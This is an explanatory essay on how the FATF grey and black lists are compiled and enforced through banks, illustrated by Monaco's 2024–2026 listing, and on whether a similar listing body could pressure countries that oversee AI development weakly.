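# FATF grey and black lists as a model for pressuring weakly regulated AI jurisdictions

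## What the FATF is and why AI policy writers cite it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Three times a year it publishes two lists of countries whose controls it considers weak, a milder one commonly called the grey list and a harsher one called the black list. The FATF has no power to punish the countries it lists, but governments have changed their laws to satisfy it. This influence has interested writers on artificial intelligence (AI) governance, several of whom propose a similar body that would rate countries on how well they oversee AI.

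### Why one lax country matters

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Suppose a drug dealer lives in a country with strict banks and has a million dollars in cash. If he pays it into his own account, the bank will ask where it came from. So he has a courier take it to a country where banks ask very little and deposit it in the account of a company he has registered under someone else's name. The company then "lends" the million to a property firm he owns at home. The money arrives by ordinary bank transfer, with a loan contract to explain it, and the dealer uses it to buy a block of flats.

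The bank at home may have followed all its rules, since it saw only a transfer from another bank and a plausible document. A check where the cash was deposited would have caught the dealer, but that bank was under another government's authority. A launderer needs only one place where that check is missing, because money that enters the banking system in one place can be moved to most others. A strict country's ability to keep out laundered money therefore depends on the controls in the laxest country it does business with.

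That country may see little reason to change, because it collects the deposits, company registration fees and jobs while most of the underlying crime happens elsewhere. Banks have little reason to step in either. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022), a review of the political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021), quotes her as saying that they have "few natural profit reasons to scrutinize financial transactions".

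### A standard without a treaty

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF in 1989 with 16 members, at first to combat the laundering of drug money. In 1990 it published 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws and institutions a state should have, such as a criminal offence of money laundering and a duty on banks to know their customers and report suspicious dealings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it extended its work to terrorist financing, and later to the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

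The Recommendations are not a treaty but what lawyers call "soft law", and states take part voluntarily. They bind a bank only once a national government has written them into domestic rules, and the FATF has no sanctioning tool of its own if a government declines to do so. It can impose membership penalties such as suspension, which remains in force against Russia. Suspension stops a country from taking part in the FATF's meetings but doesn't change the position of its banks and businesses.

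When the FATF had 16 rich-country members, a launderer could simply use a country outside it. The FATF and its members closed this gap with regional bodies, of which there are now nine, including the Asia/Pacific Group and MONEYVAL in Europe. A country that joins its regional body takes on the FATF's standards without becoming a member of the FATF. In its account of its June plenary meeting, the FATF (2026) puts the whole network at more than 200 jurisdictions, some of which, like the British Virgin Islands, are territories with their own financial laws rather than sovereign states. Zerden counted 39 FATF members in 2022, so most of the jurisdictions held to the standards are not full members of the body that writes them.

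The FATF and the regional bodies check whether a country meets the standard through mutual evaluations, peer reviews in which experts from other countries and bodies grade technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance is whether the country has the laws and institutions that the standards require. Effectiveness is whether those laws and institutions produce results, graded on eleven "immediate outcomes". Members undergo the same reviews as everyone else. The June plenary, for example, adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye. A poor review can lead to a place on one of the lists after the country has had time to improve.

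### The two lists after October 2026

The grey list's official name is "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". A country on it has what the FATF calls strategic deficiencies, and its government has made a political commitment to fix them under an action plan, a list of reforms with deadlines that it must complete to be removed. Kuwait, which joined the list in February 2026, has a short plan. It must do more to get estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones to report suspicious deals, and it must bring more laundering cases over cash carried across its borders. It must also keep its register of companies' real owners accurate, with penalties for false entries where appropriate. The drug dealer used this gap when he registered a company in someone else's name.

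The black list is officially the list of "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". The FATF calls on all other states to protect themselves against a listed country, at one of two levels. The lower level is enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks that a bank makes on a customer or payment it considers risky. The higher level adds countermeasures, which are restrictions on dealings with the country, such as refusing to let its banks open branches.

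The FATF publishes both lists on the last day of its plenaries, held each February, June and October. Its grey-list statement of 19 June (FATF, 2026) covered 22 jurisdictions, including two newcomers, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which relays a notice from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, mentions no additions, and neither does Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026). That leaves 18 jurisdictions on the grey list. The black list did not change.

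| List | What the FATF asks of other states | Jurisdictions after 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | To take its findings into account in their own risk analysis; it does not call for extra checks | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
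| Black list, extra checks only | To apply enhanced due diligence | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | To apply countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |

Countries on the grey list differ widely in their circumstances and progress. Kuwait is a rich oil exporter and the British Virgin Islands are a centre for registering companies, while Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen have struggled to maintain a functioning state. Haiti and Cameroon had already missed every deadline in their action plans by June. *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (The Star, 2026) reports that Vietnam stayed on the list in October with a warning about slow reform. The same newspaper described the four departures from the list as a clean bill of health, which is an overstatement. A country leaves once it has completed its action plan and visiting assessors have confirmed that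 the reforms are under way, but nobody certifies that criminals have stopped using its banks.

### How a listing reaches a bank

Most of the pressure comes through correspondent banking, in which one bank makes payments abroad through accounts it holds at another. For example, a customer in Nairobi might owe $50,000 to a machine maker in Ohio. His Kenyan bank has no branch in the United States and no direct access to the American payment system, but it keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. The Kenyan bank debits the customer and instructs the New York bank to make the payment. The New York bank deducts $50,000 from the Kenyan bank's account and sends it to the machine maker's bank.

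A New York bank that handles dollar payments for a Kenyan bank has never met the Kenyan bank's customer in Nairobi. It relies on the Kenyan bank to check who he is, and on Kenya's regulators to make sure the bank does such checks properly. Kenya is on the FATF's grey list, and its action plan includes better supervision of its financial institutions, which the New York bank depends on but has to take on trust. The Kenyan bank needs the relationship far more than the New York bank does, because without a correspondent it cannot easily pay or receive dollars.

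The New York bank can apply enhanced due diligence by asking for papers that show where the money came from, having a senior manager approve the relationship, and reviewing the payments more often. These checks take staff time, and on a small account they may cost more than the business earns, so the bank may prefer to end the relationship. Dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of checking them one by one is called de-risking. Zerden cites the US State Department's definition, in which a bank acts "to avoid, rather than manage, risk".

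In its June statement, the FATF wrote that it does not call for enhanced due diligence on grey-listed countries, that its standards do not envisage de-risking, and that remittances and humanitarian funds should keep flowing. But in the same paragraph, the FATF encouraged all jurisdictions to use the list in their risk analysis. After each plenary, FinCEN similarly tells American institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. These statements give compliance officers a reason to treat grey-listed countries as riskier but don't specify how much riskier.

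The black list carries much more force because some states have written it into law. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that regulated firms in Britain must apply enhanced due diligence to any business relationship with a person established in a black-listed country, and to relevant transactions in which either party is established there. An individual counts as established in a country if they live there, but not if they were only born there. Firms have to consult the FATF's own list to see which countries the rule covers, so a decision at a plenary in Paris can change a London bank's legal duties without a vote in Parliament. Until 30 June 2026 the automatic duty applied to a broader category of "high risk third countries", but it now applies only to the black list. British banks must still make extra checks wherever they judge the risk to be high, and they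 may consider geography in that judgment, but a country's place on the grey list no longer triggers those checks automatically.

Private firms thus do nearly all of the enforcement. In 2022, the FATF had a secretariat of about 65 people, while hundreds of thousands of compliance staff around the world, most of them at banks and other financial companies, watched for suspicious transactions. Market enforcement is pressure that comes from private firms reacting to a public rating rather than from a legal penalty. Britain's black-list rule only partly fits this definition because it places a legal duty on banks. The grey list fits better and is also more relevant to AI, because no country's law yet refers to a list of this kind for AI.

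A bank's departure from a grey-listed country is weak evidence, taken alone, that the listing drove it out. Correspondent banks have withdrawn from poor countries for several reasons at once. Some of the relationships stopped being profitable, and the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis added costs. A list that works through banks also has less effect on money that bypasses them. Zerden says that when banks tighten controls, criminals may turn to cryptocurrencies or to hawala, an informal system in which brokers in different countries settle payments between themselves. The October plenary agreed to apply the FATF's standards faster to virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, Europa Press reported.

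### The question for AI

The worry is that AI developers, like the drug dealer, could go abroad to avoid strict rules. Suppose a country requires developers to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities before release. A developer who finds this burdensome could move to a country without the rule, or set up a subsidiary there, and train the model in a local data centre. Customers everywhere, including in the strict country, could then use it over the internet. The developer could also publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, and no regulator could then recall it. The host country would gain investment and tax revenue, while the harm from a model that helped someone build a weapon or attack a power grid could occur anywhere. A weakly regulated AI jurisdiction,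 in this sense, is a country where advanced AI can be built, hosted or sold with little effective oversight.

The FATF appeals to people worried about weakly regulated AI jurisdictions because it spread a common standard without a treaty. It started with 16 members, and its standard reached more than 200 jurisdictions even though individual states were strongly tempted to hold out. A treaty on AI would need the consent of the countries whose lax regulation is the problem, and could take many years.

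A public list of countries that oversee AI poorly might push them to oversee it better. Whether it would depends partly on the FATF's own record, meaning whether its listings have changed what banks and governments do, and whom they have harmed. It also depends on whether AI has what the FATF could rely on: a standard that enough states accept, an assessor whose grades they believe, and gatekeepers. Gatekeepers are private firms that can refuse a listed country something it needs, as a New York bank can refuse a dollar account. A cloud provider might be a gatekeeper for AI if it had a reason to refuse service and the country could not get the same service elsewhere.

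Zerden notes that Morse's book does not examine whether the FATF's standards reduce money laundering, which Morse calls a crucial subject for further study. A list could succeed completely in getting laws passed without reducing money laundering. Similarly, an AI list could lead a country to pass a new statute and create a new agency without changing what its developers build.

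## How a country is put on the lists and taken off

The FATF grades countries on both their laws and the results those laws produce, because a country can pass a law against money laundering and never prosecute anyone under it. Poor grades of either kind can lead to a listing. Under the current procedures, a country that does badly would reach the grey list about two years after assessors visit it, and it has one of those years to fix enough problems to stay off.

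### How assessors grade a country

The assessors are mostly officials from other governments. FATF members offer them, and the FATF's president confirms a team of five or six, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The FATF's evaluation procedures (2024) require assessors to have passed a training course and to declare any conflict of interest. Every member must provide a minimum number of experts, and a member that has provided too few by June 2031 will have to pay for the shortfall.

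Seven months before the visit, the country sends the team an account of its laws and its main risks. The FATF also invites other governments to report how well the country has cooperated with them. The team then grades technical compliance, mostly from documents. It rates the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations. Assessors count only laws that are in force by the end of the visit, so a bill still before parliament doesn't improve the grade. The burden is on the country to show that it meets the standard.

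Effectiveness is harder to judge. The same team grades each of the eleven immediate outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. One outcome concerns whether the authorities investigate money laundering and punish the launderers. A country could get a good grade for a well-drafted money laundering law but a low one for this outcome if its prosecutors have hardly ever used the law. The assessors look at statistics and case studies, and interview ministries, police, supervisors and private firms during a visit of 13 to 16 working days. They can ask to see a firm without a government official in the room.

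At least 29 weeks pass between the assessors' visit and the plenary debate. In that time the country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors in person to discuss the remaining disagreements. Three outside reviewers compare the draft with the FATF's standards and earlier decisions but cannot change it. The plenary spends three or four hours on the report, mostly on a short list of contested points. It can change a grade only by consensus, so a split favors the assessors' draft over a government that objects.

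Governments then have two more weeks to object to serious errors. The FATF looks into an objection only if at least two parties raise it. The stated purpose of this last check is to keep poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand". That reputation matters because market enforcement depends on banks believing grades they cannot check themselves.

### What changed in the round that began in 2024

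The FATF evaluates countries in rounds, and it started its fifth in 2024. In October 2025 the plenary adopted the first two reports of the round, on Belgium and Malaysia. The FATF (2025) described the new evaluations as more time-bound and more focused on results. The FATF explains on its methodology page that the regional bodies move to the new method only as they finish their previous round. Old and new rules will therefore run side by side for some years.

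Assessors can pay more attention to results partly because they now regrade only the Recommendations where the country has changed its system or the FATF has changed the standard. They carry over the earlier grades for the rest, which leaves most of the visit for the eleven outcomes. Their advice is also more selective. Each report includes a roadmap of "key recommended actions", normally no more than two or three per outcome, mainly for the outcomes where the country did poorly.

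The country has three years to complete the roadmap. If an FATF member fails to do so, the FATF sends a high-level mission to meet its ministers within six months. If the mission finds too little political commitment, or the country still hasn't finished by its next report, the FATF issues a public statement that the member falls short of the standards. The plenary can also consider suspending the member. Evaluations will also become more frequent, on a six-year cycle that is shorter than the last one (FATF, 2022).

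Most countries only have to report their own progress after they are graded. A country with good grades does so after three years. If a country has even one non-compliant grade or one outcome rated low, experts from other countries check the progress it reports. The countries with the worst grades go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that prepares the two lists.

### Which countries the review group takes on

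The FATF refers a country to the review group if its evaluation meets any of four numerical triggers. Most countries now on the grey list entered the process under the previous round's triggers, which are listed on an older FATF page.

| Trigger | Previous round | Current round |
|---|---|---|
| Partially compliant or non-compliant grades, out of 40 | 20 or more | 15 or more |
| Such grades on the six core Recommendations | 3 or more | 3 or more |
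| Outcomes graded moderate or low, out of 11 | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low | 9 or more, at least 2 of them low |
| Outcomes graded low, out of 11 | 6 or more | 6 or more |

The six core Recommendations (3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20) cover the basic parts of a national system: criminalising money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions. A country with 14 weak grades, two of them on core Recommendations, would not be sent to the review group for its laws alone, but one more weak grade on any Recommendation would be enough. In the previous round, it could have had up to 19 weak grades without being sent there for its laws, as long as no more than two were on core Recommendations. The FATF presents the current round as more concerned with results, but the only numerical trigger it tightened is about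 laws.

A country that stays out of both the FATF and the regional bodies, or doesn't allow timely publication of its evaluation, becomes subject to review for that reason. Any government in the network can also nominate another country if the nominating government has direct knowledge of a serious problem there, such as a persistent refusal to cooperate with foreign investigators. A nominated country gets no observation year.

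The review group cannot work on every country with poor grades at once, so it takes those that matter most to the financial system first. The older page gives USD 5 billion in financial sector assets as an example of a country large enough for priority. That figure is out of date. On 17 October 2024 the FATF (2024) announced that, in the new round, a country that meets the referral criteria gets priority if it fits any of three descriptions:

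- It is an FATF member.
- The World Bank classes it as high-income, and it has more than two banks.
- Its financial sector is larger than USD 10 billion, measured by broad money, which is roughly its cash and bank deposits.

Other countries go into a pool, where their regional body monitors them and the review group can still take up any of them later. The FATF made the change to relieve pressure on the least developed countries, a United Nations category, and to concentrate on countries that pose more risk to others. It expected the number of low-capacity countries on the list to fall by up to half over the round. The FATF's president repeated the estimate for least developed countries in ACAMS's *FATF's new president discusses priorities, next round of evaluations*, an interview with an association of financial crime specialists. It is too early in the round to test these forecasts. The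 review process had been running since 2007, and the president said that the FATF had just published the review group's procedures for the first time.

The FATF's announcement and its procedures differ on when a least developed country should be reviewed. Under the announcement, such a country would not get priority unless the FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. Under the procedures issued the same month, a least developed country with more than USD 10 billion goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If governments can't agree, the country is spared under the announcement but reviewed under the procedures. The FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, and its summary of the amended text gives the aim of supporting low-capacity countries but doesn't resolve this difference.

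### The observation year and the action plan

When the review group takes on a country, the country first gets an observation period, which usually lasts 12 months, or two years for a least developed country. During this period, the country works through the roadmap from its evaluation and is not yet on a public list. One of four regional groups of government experts from across the network then judges whether the country has addressed each action fully, largely, partly or not at all. If it has at least largely addressed all of them, the review ends and the country is not put on the grey list.

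Otherwise the experts draw up a revised roadmap in consultation with the country, with a deadline for each action. In its public statements, the FATF calls this an action plan. The FATF asks senior politicians to commit to the plan, and once the plenary adopts it, the country goes on the grey list. If the government refuses to commit, the FATF can ask other states, in a harsher statement, to apply enhanced due diligence.

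A country may have little left to fix when it is listed. Kuwait went on the grey list in February 2026, 20 months after its evaluation report was adopted in June 2024. By then it had made significant progress on "the vast majority" of the recommended actions, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and three items were outstanding. Current procedures allow at least 29 weeks before that between the assessors' visit and the plenary, so a country on Kuwait's timetable would be listed more than two years after the visit. An AI body that copied this timetable would list countries based on visits made several generations of frontier models earlier, although the observation report would update part of the evidence.

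The outcome of a disputed listing depends on consensus rules. When the regional experts agree on a proposal, such as a finding of insufficient progress, the plenary can change it only by consensus. When the experts disagree, the question goes to the review group and then to the plenary. If neither reaches consensus, the existing position stands, so a country already under review stays there. Public statements also need the plenary's consensus. The experts are supposed to act independently of their governments, but a country's allies still have several chances to speak for it, which is relevant to whether selection is biased.

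### Progress reports and removal

The FATF updates its lists at each of its three yearly plenaries. Under the procedures of October 2024, a listed country normally reports to every second plenary, or about every eight months, but it must report to every one if it has missed the deadlines for most of its actions. A country with no immediate deadline may put off a report, in which case the FATF reprints its old statement, and a bank that relies on the list may be using information that is a year old. The entry for Haiti in February 2026 dated from June 2025. When Haiti and Syria put off their reports again in June 2026, the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), warned the firms it supervises that the statements might not reflect the current position.

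About a year after a country commits to its plan, the review group assesses the country's overall progress. It may find the progress insufficient if the country has missed the deadlines for most of its actions or has stopped cooperating. The FATF then issues a statement calling for enhanced due diligence, and may call for countermeasures if the country still fails to act.

The FATF doesn't automatically move a country to the black list for missing a deadline, and governments on the grey list can see that. According to its February 2026 statement, all deadlines had expired for Bulgaria, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Monaco, but the FATF left all five on the grey list and encouraged them to continue. Bulgaria had one action item left and Monaco two, so a harsher statement would have punished countries that had done most of the work. Haiti still had seven almost five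 years after its commitment, but the FATF recognised its efforts during a social, economic and security crisis.

Once the experts consider a plan complete, at least five people from the review process visit the country. They have to establish that the reforms are in place, that the country is sustaining them, and that its leaders still support them. They meet the agencies responsible, some private firms and a minister or official of similar rank. The visit normally lasts two days, compared with 13 to 16 working days for the original evaluation, because the team checks only the plan. The review group considers the team's report at its next meeting, and the plenary can then remove the country from the list. The plenary does not regrade the eleven outcomes at that point, so a low grade for effectiveness can stay on the country's record until its next full evaluation.

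### What a listing obliges a bank to do

The FATF asks states to weigh a grey listing in their own risk analysis, to require enhanced due diligence for Myanmar in proportion to the risk, and to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea. Countermeasures can include limits on business with the country or its people. Newsroom America reported that the October 2026 statement named four against Iran.

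Banks have a legal duty to act on an FATF listing only if their own government creates one. In its notice on the grey list, the US government only asks banks to consider the FATF's position. The Bahamian regulator went slightly further by encouraging firms to include a grey listing in their risk assessments of particular customers and transactions.

The European Union goes further than the FATF asks. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk third countries, which normally follows the FATF's decisions, and EU law requires banks to apply enhanced due diligence to business involving a country on it. A grey listing can therefore trigger checks in the EU that the FATF says it is not asking for. Britain has narrowed its rule and now requires these checks automatically only for countries on the black list, according to HM Treasury.

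In September 2026, Monaco was on both the FATF's and the EU's lists. If a company there sent €2 million to Milan and another €2 million to London that month, the bank in Milan had to make extra checks whatever it thought of the company, while the bank in London could decide for itself whether the payment looked risky enough to need them. Both banks were reacting to the same FATF listing, so the difference came entirely from domestic law. An AI list would also have uneven effects if each country decided for itself what a rating required, even if everyone accepted the ratings.

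### Monaco from June 2024 to October 2026

Monaco is a small, rich state with a large private banking business. Its trouble began with a 2023 evaluation by MONEYVAL, its regional body, and the FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024. By the account in NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), the concerns were "less about legislation than about results". The action plan contained several kinds of work:

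- understand better how people launder the proceeds of tax fraud committed abroad
- ask foreign authorities more often to seize criminal assets
- impose tougher penalties for breaches of the rules, including those on companies' real owners
- give more resources to the financial intelligence unit, the office that analyses reports of suspicious transactions
- speed up court proceedings and seize more suspected criminal property

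Monaco recruited more magistrates to the public prosecutor's office, and banks and other firms filed more reports of suspicious transactions. The staff of Monaco's financial security authority grew from around 20 to nearly 80 over four years, so the growth must have started about two years before the listing. The FATF argues that both the prospect of being named and the naming itself push countries to reform, and Monaco's early recruitment is consistent with that. But it is also consistent with the government simply accepting the criticism in its evaluation, and it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

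According to NEWS.MC, by February 2026 the FATF had accepted three progress reports from Monaco, and only two items of the plan remained. Monaco had to penalise firms more firmly for breaking the rules, and its courts had to impose sentences for money laundering that were heavy enough to deter. All the plan's deadlines had passed. During 2026 the financial security authority fined the Swiss bank UBS €6 million for compliance failings and another bank €1 million. Such fines are directly relevant to the first item. They also show how a listing can put pressure on private firms through domestic authorities, since a government that needs to show results has a reason to penalise the banks it supervises.

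In June 2026 the FATF made an initial finding that Monaco had substantially completed its plan. Tanti (2026), in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, described this as a preliminary pass, with the on-site assessment still to come. The visit had not yet happened on 11 September, when Brodie (2026) reported on the preparations in *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit*. The FATF took Monaco off the grey list on 30 October, after 28 months, so at most seven weeks passed between the visit and the decision.

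The FATF's reasons for removing Monaco from the grey list follow the action plan closely. *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality* (Brodie, 2026) lists better cooperation in tracing criminal assets abroad, tougher penalties, more resources for investigators and courts, and more effort to seize suspect property. These count as results in that officials did more than pass laws, but they measure the authorities' actions rather than the amount of criminal money in Monaco's banks.

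The EU changed its own list later. The Commission announced on 10 June 2025 that it was adding Monaco, and the change took effect on 5 August, more than 13 months after the FATF's decision. The same update removed the United Arab Emirates, which had left the grey list in February 2024. Brussels Signal (2025) warned people with money in Monaco to expect delays, more paperwork and higher costs, and said that banks might block some transfers. NEWS.MC found in October 2026 that most residents had faced extra paperwork rather than being turned away, with foreign banks asking more questions about where money came from.

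For the first 13 months of Monaco's grey-listing, a bank in the EU that asked a client from Monaco for more documents was using its own judgment or following national rules. From August 2025, EU law required extra checks. A study of how the grey list affects payments would have to separate the two periods, or it could attribute an effect of the EU's rule to the FATF's list. The EU requirement continued after Monaco left the grey list. To end it, the Commission has to adopt a new regulation, which then goes through a period of scrutiny, so banks may have to continue the checks for several more months.

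## Theories of why a list without legal force changes state behaviour

Monaco recruited magistrates and fined banks, although the FATF could not order it to do either. Researchers mostly agree that governments respond to the lists, but they disagree about why. The answer matters to anyone who wants to copy the lists, because a copy would work only if it reproduced whatever makes governments respond.

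### Banks or powerful states

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse attributes the pressure to market enforcement. She argues that the list gives banks and investors information about risk, and that they act on it by moving money away from the listed country.

In a 2023 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she explained how the list works through banks. Regulators fine banks that don't scrutinize risky customers enough, but leave banks to decide which countries are risky, and even officials disagree about what makes a country high-risk. The FATF's list gives a plain yes or no, reached by a known procedure, and a bank can put it straight into its risk model. Payments to and from the listed country then become slower and more expensive. The country's own banks are affected early and ask their government for stricter laws, something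 banks rarely do. In the Philippines, the firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied for reform.

A listed government also has nobody to bargain with when banks pull back. As Zerden notes from Morse's book, there is little point in lobbying the FATF to call the banks off, because it never told them to withdraw.

If Morse is right, the countries that rely most on cross-border banking should reform fastest, and she finds that they do. But those are also the countries the United States could hurt most, so the threat of US pressure would explain her finding nearly as well.

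The second explanation is coercion by the states that control the largest markets, and its best-known advocate is the political scientist Daniel Drezner. Bach (2007), reviewing Drezner's *All Politics Is Global*, summarises his argument as being that great powers still decide how the world economy is regulated because only they can muster enough rewards and penalties. On this view, a listing is a warning from the United States or the European Union, and a New York compliance officer's opinion of the country matters much less.

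The FATF's first blacklist is the best evidence that such lists work by coercion. It came with measures that members should be ready to take, from warnings to banks to full economic sanctions. Nershi (2021), in *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*, recounts that the FATF reviewed 29 jurisdictions in 2000 and listed 15 that June. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met every demand. Seven others made significant concessions, three did enough to avoid sanctions, and only Nauru moved too slowly. Nershi concludes that the list worked mainly through the threat and use of economic restrictions by powerful members. The FATF had already threatened one of its own members, Austria, with loss of membership, and Austria gave up a financial secrecy law to stay in.

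That list no longer exists, and today's grey list has no such menu attached, so the events of 2000 are better evidence about the present black list than about the grey one. According to Zerden, Morse counted at least eighteen official US allies among the listed countries, which is odd if the United States uses the list as a weapon. But a great power may want its allies' banks cleaned up too, and the FATF spares it some of the political damage of punishing them itself, so the objection isn't decisive.

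The two explanations also overlap, since banks care about the list largely because governments fine them. But if Morse is right, a listed country's banks should lose business even when no powerful state has a dispute with the country, whereas Drezner's explanation implies that little should happen to them in that case.

### Stigma, persuasion and belief

J. C. Sharman, another political scientist, puts more weight on the naming itself. Sharman (2007) treats a country's reputation as a shared social fact built from associations, feelings and cues, rather than as a record of past behaviour that investors use to predict what it will do next. The paper uses this view to explain how small states come to be classed as tax havens. Sharman's *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009) applies the idea to blacklists, drawing on interviews, documents and data from seven tax havens as well as Austria and Switzerland.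 It treats a listing as a speech act, a statement that changes the thing it describes, much as a jury's verdict turns a defendant into a convict. Investors then leave, or the government fears they will.

Suppose two countries have equally weak laws and every investor knows it. If the FATF lists only one, investors learn nothing new about its laws, but on Sharman's view that country will still suffer more than the other. This is compatible with Morse's own talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, where she said that part of the list's power comes from grouping middle-income economies with places like Yemen and Syria.

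Jakobi (2015), in *Global Networks against Crime*, doubts that shame alone would be enough to change state behaviour. Countries on the first blacklist knew that sanctions could follow, so the FATF's naming and shaming always carried a threat. She expects the same tactic to work less well in fields where no coercive measure backs it up.

The "managerial" school of international law, associated with Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, considers threats mostly irrelevant. In its view, most states mean to keep their commitments, and those that fail usually find the rules unclear or lack the staff and money to apply them. It therefore favours discussion, training and help. The FATF network provides much of this. Jakobi describes how the United States and other rich countries helped set up the Caribbean regional body in 1992 and helped fund its secretariat. For many years, even the smallest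 donor gave more than a member paid in fees.

Help probably explains some of the reform in poor countries. Morse observed in her talk that Germany, which was not on the list, was slower to adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing than some listed countries. Help does much less to explain this difference, since Germany had plenty of lawyers. Persuasion may matter more after a law is passed. A government that acted only out of fear has little reason to keep enforcing the law once the inspectors leave, but officials who came to think it useful might keep using it.

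Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance suggest that a "rational myth" may explain the reforms. In sociology, the term means a practice that organisations adopt because everyone accepts it as rational, without checking whether it works. On their account, governments reform because they believe that a listing will hurt, whether or not it does. A finance minister has reason to believe this, because he can't test it safely, his own bankers are alarmed, and the ministers he meets abroad are all working to stay off the list.

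If a list changes behaviour because governments believe that being listed will harm them, it could work without harming anyone. But it would be fragile, because a few governments that ignored a listing and suffered no harm could permanently destroy that belief. A new body would also have to create the belief from nothing.

The five explanations lead to different expectations about which countries act and what happens to their money.

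| Explanation | Which countries should reform first | What should happen to money flows after a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Market enforcement | Those that rely most on foreign banks | They fall, even if no government orders restrictions |
| Coercion by large markets | Those most exposed to American or European penalties | They fall where a powerful state imposes or threatens restrictions |
| Reputation and stigma | Those that live by investors' trust, such as offshore centres | They fall, or officials fear that they will, even if investors learn nothing new |
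| Persuasion and help | Those that receive help or already have capable officials, listed or not | No fall is needed |
| Rational myth | Those whose officials most fear a loss | No general fall, and much of the reform is for show |

### The government's choice as an inequality

All five can be fitted into one simple model of what a government weighs up after a bad evaluation. It reforms if

*p* × *L* + *S* > *C*

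where *p* is the chance that the FATF will list the country if it does nothing, *L* is the loss the government expects from a listing, *S* is the loss of standing it expects from being known as a laggard, and *C* is the cost of reform. The model assumes that reform removes the risk of listing altogether, which is generous. *C* should include political costs as well as salaries and computers, because some of the people who profit from lax rules may be friends of the government.

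A hypothetical country puts the chance of being listed at 60% and the resulting loss at $500 million. Reform would cost $200 million, and failing to reform would damage the country's standing, which it values at $50 million, whether or not it was listed. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of 0.6 × $500 million + $50 million = $350 million, so the government reforms. With these figures, it would reform whenever it thought the chance of listing was above 30%.

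Morse, Drezner and Sharman disagree mainly about the source of *L*, the cost of being listed, though stigma also raises *S*. The managerial school focuses on *C*, the cost of reform. For Case-Ruchala and Nance, the *L* that matters is the minister's estimate. Suppose a listing would really cost the country only $50 million. A minister who knew this would value reform at 0.6 × 50 + 50 = $80 million, less than its $200 million cost, and refuse. One who still believed the $500 million figure would go ahead. But if donors paid $130 million of the reform cost, the country would pay only $70 million, and even the well-informed minister would agree to reform.

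The model also shows why a threat that works leaves little visible damage. For example, the FATF might warn ten countries. Nine are like the first country above, so they reform in time, stay off the list and lose nothing from a listing. The tenth does little business with foreign banks and would lose only $100 million if listed. Its sum is 0.6 × 100 + 50 = $110 million, less than the $200 million cost of reform, so it does not reform and the FATF lists it. A researcher who measures the damage to listed countries will find this $100 million loss but miss the $500 million loss that each of the other nine reformed to avoid.

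Small measured losses therefore do not show whether the threat is real, since the rational myth also implies small losses. Better evidence would come from watching banks directly, or from countries that had a lot to lose and were listed anyway because their reforms took too long. The effect of a listing is also hard to isolate because the FATF publishes a bad evaluation a year or more beforehand, and a cautious bank may already have reacted by the time the country is listed.

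### Five conditions for the tool to work

Jakobi asked whether other fields could copy the FATF and concluded that its success depended on circumstances that rarely occur together. The theories suggest that a similar list would need five conditions. Market enforcement requires all five. Coercion could work without private gatekeepers if a powerful state imposed the penalties itself, and persuasion could have some effect with just a standard, a respected assessor and money for training.

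1. An agreed standard. A government can lower its chance of being listed only if it knows which reforms count. The FATF did not start by seeking worldwide agreement. Jakobi points out that a few states with the most important financial markets agreed first and pressed the rest later, and she thinks a voluntary standard that begins with a broad and varied membership could be weaker. The United States also had strong reasons of its own to lead. Its banks were complaining about the burden of its laundering laws in an increasingly competitive world market, and treaties with individual countries gave it little influence over how foreign banks behaved.

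2. A credible assessor. Banks have to trust grades that they can't check. Zerden reports that Morse traces the FATF's power to its expertise, its access to information and its legitimacy, as well as to coercive pressure. The listing of American allies probably helps, because it makes the grades look less like favours. Market size is no substitute for this trust. The European Commission tried to draw up a similar list of its own in 2019, and Morse treats the attempt as a failure.

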